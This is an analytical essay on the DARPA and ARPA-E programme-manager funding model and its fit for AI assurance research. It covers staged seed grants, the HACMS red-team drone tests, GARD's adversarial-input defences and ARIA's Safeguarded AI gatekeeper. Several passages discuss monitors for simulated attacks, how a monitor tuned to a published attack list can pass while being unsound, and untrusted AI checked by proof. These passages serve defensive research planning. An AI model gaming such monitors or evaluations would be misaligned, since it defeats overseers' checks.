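Managers look for problems by talking to military officers, and for solutions by visiting researchers and inviting them to brainstorm. In the 1990s a university researcher showed one manager a graph with two data points, which suggested that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties in a predictable way. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program", received a third by fax the next day, and sent a small grant. The manager also called a researcher at IBM, who turned out to be working on the same thing, and gave him about $2 million. Fuchs tells this story in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, drawing on one of some 50 interviews with managers, academics and people in industry.

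A plan for a full programme has to answer the Heilmeier questions, which take their name from George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977:

- What is the aim, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does that approach fall short?
- What is new about the plan, and why should it work?
- Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change for them?
- What could go wrong?
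- What is the likely cost?
- How much time does it need?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, would show whether it has worked?

Ranka doesn't think that good answers make success likely. They mainly expose plans that nobody has thought through.

The manager has to persuade only two people, the head of their office and the agency's director, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*. The manager then publishes a call with the programme's goals and measures of progress, often holds a workshop where companies and universities can form teams, and gives them 45 to 60 days to apply. Ranka says research starts about six months after approval, although the steps Ranka describes add up to nearly eight.

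DARPA doesn't rely on outside peer review to choose proposals. Jackel typically received five to ten times as many proposals as the budget would cover, ranked them with a handful of other government employees, and took the list to the director, who decided how far down the list to fund. Elliott describes choosing the proposals and then asking the office's leaders to approve them. Managers therefore have a little less personal control over selection than the agency's reputation suggests. They often fund rival approaches to the same problem. One told Fuchs that six teams were better than four because, if all four failed, "maybe you left the wrong two out".

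The teams work to milestones. In a programme on optical connections inside computer chips, the first phase lasted nine months and the second two years. Teams had to set measurable targets for every six months. Elliott met the lead researchers twice a year, at meetings of up to 200 people, and had working-group calls five times a week. Jackel, an experimental physicist, helped plan and run the robot tests. Both reported to their superiors only about once a year.

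Managers can also change the plan. Elliott had spent $10–12 million over four years on software that extracted causal knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced it with a fine-tuned model, which worked at least as well on the first attempt. Elliott calls this a technical failure because he hadn't foreseen how fast the field would move.

When a programme ends, someone else has to adopt the result, usually the armed forces or a company. Ranka estimates that 5 to 10 of every 100 programmes meet their goals and reach users. This is consistent with Elliott's view that very few fail completely, because most advance their field in some way. Ranka doesn't count a programme as a failure if the problem was too hard, only if the manager misunderstood it or prepared badly. This is a sensible way to treat staff who take risks, but outsiders can learn very little from it about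 how often the agency succeeds.

### Why give one person so much power?

Azoulay, who also led the Howard Hughes study, and his co-authors identify four features that DARPA and ARPA-E share. The agencies are administratively flexible, with few layers of management and freedom from many government rules on hiring and contracts. Programme managers design their own programmes, choose the projects and manage them closely. Azoulay and his co-authors suspect that these features work best together, because a manager who can pick risky projects but can't alter them has no way to limit the losses. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

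The US National Science Foundation's experience suggests that permission to take risks isn't enough by itself. The foundation let its staff commit up to 5% of its funds to promising ideas without normal peer review, but they used about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project. Perhaps permanent officials have more to lose from an embarrassing grant than a manager who will leave in three years.

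Close management seems to conflict with the evidence that researchers do bolder work when nobody holds them to a plan. Azoulay and colleagues respond that in this model the manager does the exploring, by trying several approaches and tolerating failure in any one. Each team may have less freedom than a scientist funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, even if the programme as a whole explores more unfamiliar ideas.

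Fuchs puts more weight on the manager's contacts. In research on social networks, a broker is the only link between otherwise unconnected people. DARPA managers often start in this position, because leading scientists will show early results to a possible funder while hiding them from rivals. But Fuchs does not regard managers as brokers in the usual sense, because DARPA requires the researchers it funds to present their work to one another at workshops, and the manager decides which of their common ideas to support. This support also influences other funders. One manager said that DARPA's money gave IBM the confidence to spend its own, and a professor said that the National Science Foundation usually provided funding after DARPA had paid for the first results.

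These interviews are better evidence of how managers can influence a field than of how often they succeed. Fuchs studied four semiconductor technologies from one DARPA office. Two had already gone into mainstream chips and experts considered the other two promising, so the sample contained no clear failures.

### Do managers choose better than reviewers?

ARPA-E's managers, whom the agency calls program directors, see outside reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the managers' choices with those that scores alone would have produced. The data covered 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. If a manager funded nine proposals, Goldstein and Kearney labelled any that weren't among the nine with the highest average scores as "promoted".

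Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. Choosing without regard to the scores would have given about 69%, so the managers came closer to ignoring the scores than to following them. They seem to have favoured proposals that at least one reviewer loved, much as a golden ticket scheme does. An extra point on a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rise of 16 percentage points in its chance of funding. An extra point on its lowest score was associated with a rise of only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

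They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among those with equal average scores. This is weaker evidence that they prefer novelty, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of 15 that Goldstein and Kearney tested.

Promoted projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress. But there were too few projects to rule out a large difference. Promoted projects were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to have a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

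Even an exact tie wouldn't show that managers choose better than reviewers. Managers might have spotted good projects the reviewers missed, or the scores might have had so little to do with results that a lottery would have done equally well. To find out which, ARPA-E would have to fund some of the high-scoring proposals its managers turned down. The data also end when the oldest projects were only six years old, too early to see whether any changed the energy industry.

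Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's managers often changed projects after selection, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to good. Projects that managers had cut produced fewer early results than others that ended up a similar size. Managers may have cut the weaker projects, but the disruption could also have reduced the results. Cuts were less common than extensions, and in the data for the 2024 paper, the average project grew from 2.2 years to 2.7.

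### What happened to the start-ups?

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compared them with 1,262 other young American clean-technology firms. The ARPA-E start-ups filed patents at about twice the rate of the other firms, after adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment.

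Rejected applicants had no such advantage, and neither did firms with grants from another office in the same department. So the difference doesn't seem to come just from the kind of firm that applies or from public money in general. But managers may have picked firms that were about to patent more anyway, or encouraged the firms they funded to file patents, since ARPA-E treats patents as a sign of success.

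ARPA-E's start-ups had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, staying in business, finding a buyer or going public. The best estimate was that they raised nearly twice as much venture capital as closely matched firms, but the plausible range ran from 30% less to five times as much, so the programme may still have had an effect. They did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised about a tenth as much as other clean-technology firms, but here too the managers may simply have picked stronger companies.

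ARPA-E objected in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) that the study left out companies that grew from university projects, such as the battery firm QuantumScape, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that the study included only firms that existed when they won their awards, to keep the comparison fair.

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, thought the agency was better judged by its rare, large successes. He pointed to three companies worth a combined $8.5 billion, compared with $3.3 billion of ARPA-E funding to date, and loosely called this a 19% annual return for taxpayers. But private investors also paid to create that value, and the companies belong to their shareholders, not to taxpayers. Danielson worked for an investment firm that had a stake in QuantumScape. He was right, though, that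 a study of 25 start-ups can easily miss the rare successes that matter most.

### Forgotten failures and departing managers

People who argue for DARPA nearly always mention the internet, and few could name a programme that failed. Azoulay and colleagues reply that one huge success can justify many failures, but this is true of any funder whose results vary so much. To learn whether DARPA gets more such successes for its money, researchers would need a full record of its programmes, and Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had ever had access to its internal archives.

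Even with full records, the comparison would take a long time. Suppose one project in 1,000 at an ordinary funder transforms its field, compared with two in 1,000 at an agency like DARPA. After 500 projects, the DARPA-like agency would still have a 37% chance of having no such success.

The results also depend on who is hired as programme manager. Elliott says that DARPA traditionally looked for ambition, big ideas and good communication, gave little thought to management experience, and too often counted on "some sort of magic" to do the rest. He regrets taking on too many programmes at once and learning late how much of the work was managing people. DARPA can decline to renew a weak manager's contract, and one bad appointment among 100 managers does limited harm. A safety funder with two or three managers would be much less protected against a bad appointment.

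Managers often leave before anyone knows whether their programmes worked. At ARPA-E, designing a programme can take the first 18 months of a three-year contract, and projects usually last three years, so a manager who takes that long and leaves on schedule will miss at least half of the work. Short terms do bring in new ideas, and managers have less reason to make safe choices when they have no long career at the agency to protect. But someone has to take over the unfinished programmes, and Ranka says that managers don't usually join to run other people's. Jackel learned a lot from running programmes he had taken over, which suggests that handovers can work if the agency plans for them.

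DARPA also has a wealthy military customer, which most funders lack. Elliott considers both this customer and the clear mission that comes with it important. He says that people who worked at HSARPA, a short-lived homeland security version, partly blame its collapse on the lack of such a customer. Fuchs argued in Issues in Science and Technology that a military buyer isn't essential. The government owned most computers in 1960, but by the 1990s commercial computing had overtaken military computing, and DARPA still funded work that led to widely used microprocessors. Fuchs accepted that new technology needs some kind of market, and thought that clean energy would need a carbon price or a similar rule to create one.

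### Does assurance research fit the model?

Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge statement that there was no evidence the model would work well as a fund for general science. Azoulay and colleagues recommend it only under three conditions: the research has a mission with measurable goals; the technology exists but few people have explored it and it could improve a great deal; and the surrounding innovation system is inefficient, so good ideas struggle to reach users without help.

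Assurance has a clear mission, but only parts of it have measurable goals. ARPA-E asked for ways to store electricity at $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry adopted that figure as a benchmark. An assurance programme manager could ask for proofs about a given kind of software at a set cost, or for a monitor that catches 99% of simulated attacks with few false alarms.

"Understanding what a model is thinking" is much less suitable. It resembles the US government's project to revolutionise understanding of the brain, which Azoulay and colleagues consider a poor fit because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. Interpretability could still qualify if the manager set a concrete test, such as hiding faults in models and counting how many each team finds. The manager would need to keep changing the kinds of fault, or teams would get good at finding only the kinds used in the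 test.

Most assurance methods are young enough for the DARPA model. Sparse autoencoders went from early tests to serious doubts in about two years. Formal verification is much older, but AI-written proofs have given it new room to improve. Research on what "safe" should mean may be too early for this model, because a manager can't set useful milestones for definitions that nobody has found yet.

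It is less clear who would buy the results. Britain's hundreds of assurance companies provide some demand for better tools, but the main users for frontier models are a few developers and government testers such as the AI Security Institute. A developer would welcome a cheap way to find faults, but has much less reason to pay for a test that might delay a profitable release. Such a test mostly benefits other people, which is a good argument for public funding but also means that a programme could meet every milestone and produce a method nobody uses. A government could create demand by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release, much as a carbon price would create demand for clean energy.

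A good manager could also rewrite a plan that AI progress has made out of date, as Elliott did, and negotiate access to models. With a large budget and government backing, the manager could negotiate once with each developer for every team in the programme, and get terms that a small university group would be unlikely to get alone.

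## How does a small first grant become a full programme?

DARPA managers often pay for a small test, called a seedling, before they ask for money for a full programme. In the silicon-germanium case, the manager asked for a third data point before paying for "a small seedling", as the manager calls it in an interview quoted in Fuchs's lecture slides, *ARPA*. The much larger sum went to IBM, whose researchers were already working on the idea.

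DARPA can also start a programme with small grants and fund fewer teams in each later phase. In its programme on optical connections inside chips, which Fuchs also studied, about five teams began with "super-seedlings" and four reached the second phase. Only one, led by Sun Microsystems, reached the third, which was worth $44 million over five and a half years.

A seedling, unlike an ordinary small grant, is meant to help a programme manager decide whether to fund an idea further. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office gives priority to short studies and proof-of-concept experiments that help a manager answer the Heilmeier questions, such as why an idea should work. A clear "no" is useful because it frees the money for another idea. *Real Options Approach to SBIR Program* (2021) borrows a term from finance and treats a staged grant as an option, in which the funder invests a little first and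 can then invest more or cancel.

### DARPA's fast routes

A small first grant loses much of its value if the contract takes longer to arrange than the research takes to do. At DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, signing a contract could take six months or more after a proposal arrived, according to DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017). The office introduced a faster procedure, also called Disruptioneering, for programmes of $5 million or less. Applicants could have as little as 30 days to write a proposal, with at most eight pages on the technical work. DARPA aimed to get from idea to contract in under 90 days, and eventually in under 75. The first phase would last three to six months, and a second phase of 12 to 15 months would follow only if the results justified it.

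DARPA's current target is looser, promising awards within 120 days of publishing a call. It published one on 14 October 2026 with proposals due on 14 December, so half of the 120 days will have passed before the reviewers can start.

AI Exploration, which DARPA launched in 2018, uses the same process (Feldman, 2018, *DARPA Sets Up Fast Track for Third Wave AI*). According to ExecutiveGov, each award is worth up to $1 million, work starts within three months of the announcement, and researchers have 18 months to find out whether the idea is feasible. In 2023 about 200 people from companies, universities and government suggested new directions for trustworthy AI at two workshops, and DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* says their ideas inform later AI Exploration calls.

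DARPA has also used Disruptioneering for AI assurance. Under its February 2026 call, *CLARA*, teams try to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions by proof. A feasibility study and an optional proof of concept can together cost at most $2 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA (2026) amended the call to give applicants more time and moved the planned award date to 16 June, 126 days after the call came out.

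Even an AI Exploration project that runs on schedule takes 21 months from announcement to answer. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete grows eightfold in that time. AI Forge is a 2026 initiative of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for university-led work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. NSF says the partners will revisit the initiative's research challenges every six months, which allows for such rapid change. Projects should last a year at most and cost from about $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a page by the consultancy EverGlade.

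### What a cheap test is worth

Suppose a funder has £100 million, a full programme costs £10 million, and 5% of the available ideas are sound, meaning a programme based on one would succeed. If the funder backs ten ideas outright, it can expect 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 successes.

Now suppose that each idea first gets a £0.5 million seedling, which 80% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones pass. The chance that any one idea passes is

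(0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 0.135

The expected cost per idea is therefore £0.5 million for the seedling plus 0.135 × £10 million for a possible programme, or £1.85 million, so the budget covers about 54 ideas. Each has a 4% chance of being sound and passing, which gives about 2.2 expected successes. The funder runs seven full programmes instead of ten, but about 30% of them succeed instead of 5%.

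The result depends on how well the seedling separates sound ideas from unsound ones:

| Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | Ideas tried | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seedling | No seedling | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 54 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 53 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 5% | 73 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 40% | 21 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 18 | 0.45 |

If half of each kind pass, the seedling is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. The funder spends £9 million on tests, learns nothing from them, and ends up worse off than if it had skipped them.

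A test doesn't have to be very good to be worthwhile, though. Write *p* for the share of ideas that are sound, *s* and *f* for the shares of sound and unsound ideas that pass, and *c* and *C* for the costs of a seedling and a programme. Seedlings beat outright funding when

(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*) > *c*/*C*

With these costs, sound ideas need to pass only about five percentage points more often than unsound ones. The table also suggests that funders should be strict. Halving the share of unsound ideas that pass helps much more than halving the share of sound ideas that fail, because there are 19 unsound ideas for every sound one and each mistake costs £10 million.

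This assumes that the funder can find 54 ideas as good as the first ten, which is doubtful in a field as small as assurance. With only ten ideas available, seedlings would lower the expected successes from 0.5 to 0.4, though the funder would have over £80 million left. If there were plenty of further ideas but only 2% of them were sound, the funder could expect about 1.2 successes, still more than twice as many as from funding ten ideas outright. However, it may have to spend some of its money on attracting people with new ideas.

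### Small and large awards in energy research

The best evidence on first-stage grants comes from the US government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. In 2013 an energy firm could win up to $150,000 for nine months of proof-of-concept work, then apply for up to $1 million more. Sabrina Howell, who later co-wrote the Air Force study, used the Energy Department's rankings of applicants to compare firms just above and below the cutoff for the first award. The officials ranking the firms didn't know where the cutoff would fall.

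*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reports that the first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. Howell thinks it unlikely that the award worked mainly by showing investors which firms were good, so the money itself probably mattered.

Firms that won the first award also later had about 2.5 times as many patents, weighted by citations, as they would have had without it. That is an increase of 150%, though Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, calls it 250%. A different statistical model in the same report gives an increase of only about 30%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The effect was larger for young firms and fell by about a fifth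 with each award a firm had already won. Department officials were already wary of "SBIR mills", firms that live on one small grant after another, and a seedling fund could easily attract similar applicants.

The second award cost nearly seven times as much as the first and did much less for the money. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Too few firms applied for the second award to compare those just above and below a cutoff, so Howell compared winners with losers directly. If officials picked the better firms, that method makes the second award look more effective than it was.

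Of the first-stage winners, 37% never applied for the second award, and they included some of the most promising firms. Of those that didn't apply, 19% had raised venture capital within two years of the first award, compared with 8% of those that did apply. The second award may have achieved less partly because it went to firms that investors had passed over. Howell calculates that in 2012 the money for second awards could have paid for 750 more first awards, but doesn't recommend the change. Many firms may apply for the first award only because the larger second one might follow.

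Once Howell controlled for which firms had won grants, officials' rankings did not predict later patenting. If reviewers of assurance proposals are no better at predicting results, a funder would learn more from a few extra seed grants than from a longer review. The grants' effect on later funding is less likely to carry over to assurance research. The energy firms were developing products that might attract investors, while a team that builds a better test for dangerous capabilities may have no investors when its first grant ends.

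### How often does ARPA-E stop a project?

ARPA-E releases money in stages within each project. Program directors review progress with every team each quarter and rate it green, yellow or red, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. They can end a failing project, but did so in only 25 of the 440 cases in the data (about 6%). By comparison, 86% of ideas in the worked example stop at the seedling stage.

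ARPA-E therefore uses its reviews mostly to fix projects, not to choose among them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the average budget grew by $0.2 million. Goldstein and Kearney describe ending, shrinking or expanding a project as options that let the agency take more risk at the start. That argument is weaker if managers hardly ever end projects, although the threat of ending one may be enough to make teams change course.

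An ARPA-E project with a red rating had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some projects with several red quarters in a row recovered and finished. An automatic rule, such as stopping a project after two red ratings, would have ended those projects. But managers can also change the milestones, so a rating may improve because the work improved or because the target became easier. ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed, so nobody can tell from its data which of these happened.

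The person who picked a project also has a reason to believe it can recover. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that at another energy office, which ran much larger demonstration projects, independent assessors examined projects at key points to reduce this kind of bias. A safety funder could do the same cheaply by asking someone with no stake in the seedling to read its results before the manager commits £10 million.

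### After a good first result

A successful seed grant can leave a team with a project too big for small grants and too unproven for other funders. Otherlab recalls in *The case for ambitious energy R&D in the US* that venture investors wouldn't fund its ideas before ARPA-E did, and that the technologies still weren't ready for the market after that funding. The National Academies found that energy companies at this stage have few other sources of money. Lowry (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* that the Academies want Congress to triple the budget of SCALEUP, which supports earlier ARPA-E winners, to about $120 million a year.

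An assurance method that has worked once on an open model is in a similar position. It may need several million pounds of engineering and computing before a developer could use it, and the developer may not want to pay. In the worked example, £73 million of the £100 million goes to full programmes. A funder that spends everything on seedlings will have no money left to develop the promising ideas it finds. Funders can also cancel a planned second stage, as ARIA did with second phases in Safeguarded AI.

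Delays between stages can break up a team. The first energy award paid for nine months of work, but the second arrived in two parts, roughly two and three years after the first. Keeping three researchers at £100,000 a year each for the 15 months between the end of the first award and the first part of the second would cost £375,000, three-quarters of the example seedling's price. Without that money, the people who know why the experiment worked may have taken other jobs by the time the programme starts. The programme may also need ten engineers, and a university group will struggle to recruit them if their contracts depend on the next review.

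DARPA reduces the delay in Disruptioneering by making applicants propose all the phases at the start, with the second as an option, so a successful team doesn't have to enter a new competition. A small bridging grant, paid automatically to every team that passes, would also help.

Disruptioneering contracts also tie payments to milestones, which can reward teams for whatever is easiest to measure. A team that promises a monitor that catches 95% of the attacks on a published list can reach that figure by tuning the monitor to the list, even if the idea is unsound. If 40% of unsound ideas pass this way instead of 10%, the funder's expected successes drop from 2.2 to 0.85. Another team should therefore write the final test and keep it secret until the work is finished.

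Even an honest result may not hold on a larger model. The 2023 tests of sparse autoencoders on small open models could not show how reliable the method would be on a commercial model. One DARPA manager dealt with a similar problem by requiring teams to use processes compatible with standard chip production. The manager told Fuchs that a record result from "the basement" was no use if the rest of the industry couldn't reproduce the process.

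An assurance funder could require every seedling to include one test on the largest open model available. If the test added £0.25 million to the cost and halved the share of unsound ideas that pass, expected successes would rise from 2.2 to about 2.5. If it added £0.5 million, the gain would disappear. Shared access to models and computing could keep the cost down, and AI Forge's organisers plan to provide both to university teams at frontier scale.

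### What can a few months settle?

A seedling is worth running if a few months' work can distinguish a sound idea from an unsound one. Many assurance questions can be tested this way. For example, researchers can hide faults in a model and count how many a new tool finds, or repeat a surprising experiment on two other models. They can also ask AI agents to prove a stated property of a real piece of software and have a computer check the proofs. A failure in any of these tests is informative, and AI agents that write code are making such tests faster.

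Some tests are informative mainly when the method fails. If attackers get past a new monitor in the first month, the monitor needs a different design. If they don't, the monitor may be secure, or the attackers may have been too weak. A funder can still use such a test to reject bad ideas, and most ideas are bad, but it should plan a harder test before paying for a full programme.

A short project can't include enough tests to show that failures are extremely rare. It also can't show whether a training method will work on much more capable models that nobody has built, or whether developers will keep using a tool that slows them down.

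Seedlings probably work least well for theory. Six months of work on what "safe" should mean may produce no usable definition even if the approach is sound, so sound and unsound ideas would pass at nearly the same rate, as in the last row of the table. The deadline would also push researchers towards definitions they can publish quickly, which is another reason to give theorists long grants instead.

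## What happened when DARPA and ARIA funded assurance directly?

DARPA and ARIA have both put expert managers in charge of assurance programmes, so funders can judge this model by more than energy start-ups. The best-documented case is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme of the 2010s that tried to build vehicle software free of whole classes of flaws.

Attackers often break into a computer through a programming mistake such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Testing finds only some of these mistakes, so HACMS researchers wanted machine-checked proof that a vehicle's critical software contained none. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that the programme limited the problem by assuming that attackers could read all the source code but couldn't touch the vehicle, and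 that the hardware worked correctly. Kathleen Fisher started the programme, and Launchbury and Richards also managed it.

### Building on a proved kernel

HACMS relied on the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach. In 2009, a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, had published a proof that seL4's code meets its specification. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of code, and it took 11 person-years, plus nine more to build the tools for it. According to Fisher and colleagues, DARPA would have had much less confidence in HACMS without seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof.

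Proving all of the helicopter's original mission software correct was impractical. It had 87,000 lines, which would have taken about 96 person-years at seL4's rate, even if the effort grew no faster than the code. So the researchers used seL4 to divide the computer into partitions, where a program in one partition can't change anything in another without permission. Engineers could then leave old, unreliable software in one partition and rebuild only the critical parts.

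### Attackers with the source code

The air team worked on a hobby quadcopter that all the researchers could study and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Computerworld puts the team's budget at US$18 million over four and a half years, shared by NICTA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Galois and the University of Minnesota.

DARPA also hired a Red Team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. At the start, the Red Team took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers had thought the helicopter was immune. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the Red Team broke into it within an hour.

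In the first phase, the air team produced about 80,000 lines of new quadcopter software, much of it in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The new version lacked some features, including about a fifth of the original's GPS navigation. The Red Team had six weeks and all the source code but failed to break in.

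The test was harder in the second phase. The air team put seL4 on both vehicles' mission computers and left the camera software in a partition running ordinary Linux. DARPA then gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside that partition, as if the attackers had already broken in. After six weeks, the Red Team could wreck the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned.

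In February 2017 the helicopter flew near a Boeing site in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but never endangered the flight. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. In its final report, the Red Team said it found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in any formally verified component it assessed in the last phase.

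This is unusually strong evidence for an assurance method, because skilled people with full information tried to make it fail. The comparison with the original vehicles is less fair, because the quadcopter's radio link had no encryption and Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety, not security. Careful conventional engineering might have stopped some of the first attacks too, though probably not all of them. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a demonstration at the hacking conference DEF CON in which attackers entered a conventionally built quadcopter through its camera and overwrote its encryption keys. The version built with formal methods withstood their attacks.

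Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure. Its flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that had no proof, and Ivory guarantees only that a program avoids certain errors, not that it does the right thing. Proofs also depend on their assumptions. When the programming researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs, he found bugs even in CompCert, in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware.

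### Eight years later, few buyers

HACMS produced tools that industry could use. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter themselves, and NICTA released seL4 as open source in 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. DARPA later applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher notes that a US defence act also required the Pentagon to study them.

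Yet in June 2025 Fisher, by then deputy director of DARPA's information office, complained that defence companies had the tools and were "choosing to leave the doors open" (Breaking Defense, *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack*, 2025). She and her colleagues had listed the likely reasons in 2017. Few people knew how to write such proofs (a 2006 study put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000), the work delayed products, and software companies rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs caused.

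DARPA is now paying for adoption. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that DARPA funds jointly with each of the armed services. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for its project, partly because it expected less internal resistance. A smaller scheme offers seed funding to toolmakers that team up with defence contractors, and its projects begin and end with a red-team test. The Capstone projects will measure how much time, money and expertise the methods require. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* had already concluded that the methods cost less than traditional testing, but the need for DARPA's money suggests that the armed services were not convinced.

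A funder that wants working protection, and not just proof that protection is possible, should therefore budget for persuading and training the first users.

### Two programmes on machine learning

DARPA (2019) launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) to protect machine learning from inputs designed to fool it. In one example, small changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks. GARD's teams were supposed to develop a theory of these weaknesses and build defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

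The results listed on DARPA's *GARD* page are mostly for testing defences. They include Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks; an image dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors; and a Google collection of sample defences for researchers to practise on. Another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, began outside the programme, and GARD worked to develop it further. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending.

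Shared tests are valuable because researchers in this field had often evaluated their own defences badly. But a defence can be the best available and still fall far short of the guarantee in GARD's name. Unlike HACMS, which could build on an existing proof, GARD had to find the theory first.

AI Quantified, a later and even more ambitious DARPA programme, tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when an AI system will have a given ability and when it won't. Some teams work on the theory, and others test it on real models. The company Kitware leads the testing and is building a toolkit for it called MAGNET, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*.

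AI Quantified had not produced its guarantee for frontier models when Casper and colleagues wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The separate testing teams are a sensible precaution because they have less reason than the theorists to judge weak results generously.

DARPA (2026) consulted likely users before research began under AI Forge, its newer university initiative. Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. This may help with adoption, but companies could also steer the agenda towards problems that suit them.

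### ARIA's gatekeeper plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 with £59 million, also relies on mathematical proof. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to use powerful AI in places where a mistake could be disastrous, such as a power grid, without having to trust the AI.

Under the plan, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen. A powerful AI, locked in a secure facility, would design a controller and write a proof that the controller met the specification. The controller could go into use only after a small, trusted program had checked the proof. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

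One such proof uses a barrier function *B*, which gives every state *x* of the grid a number. If the controlled grid moves from state *x* to state *f*(*x*) at each step, the AI has to find a *B* for which

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every possible starting state
- *B*(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state
- *B*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ 0 whenever *B*(*x*) ≤ 0

*B* then starts at zero or below and no step can take it above zero, so the grid never reaches an unsafe state. Finding *B* may be very hard, but checking it is usually much easier, and it doesn't matter whether the AI that found it is trustworthy. The guarantee applies only to the model, though, and a real grid may do things that *f* leaves out.

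The original thesis, from early 2024, also had a political aim. ARIA hoped working examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. The first would build a mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs, and software for people and AI systems to use it. ARIA also funded six teams in the first area to study how the technology should fit with law, ethics and government. The second area would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and other fields.

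In machine learning, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. It then planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation.

Bidding for that award took a lot of work. In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals from first-phase teams and anyone else, due by 1 October. Proposals had to be 30 to 50 pages long, with at most 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. Companies and universities could take part only through a separate non-profit, which had to be based in the UK and have excellent cybersecurity and an independent board. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

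### How ARIA stopped the £18 million award

Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, which matched METR's measurements. He now thought general-purpose models would soon learn most of what the special team was supposed to teach them. As the deadline approached, he told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants.

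It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could halt the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA announced the decision on 28 November.

In the following months, ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications in energy, supply chains and similar fields, but let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of them. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive.

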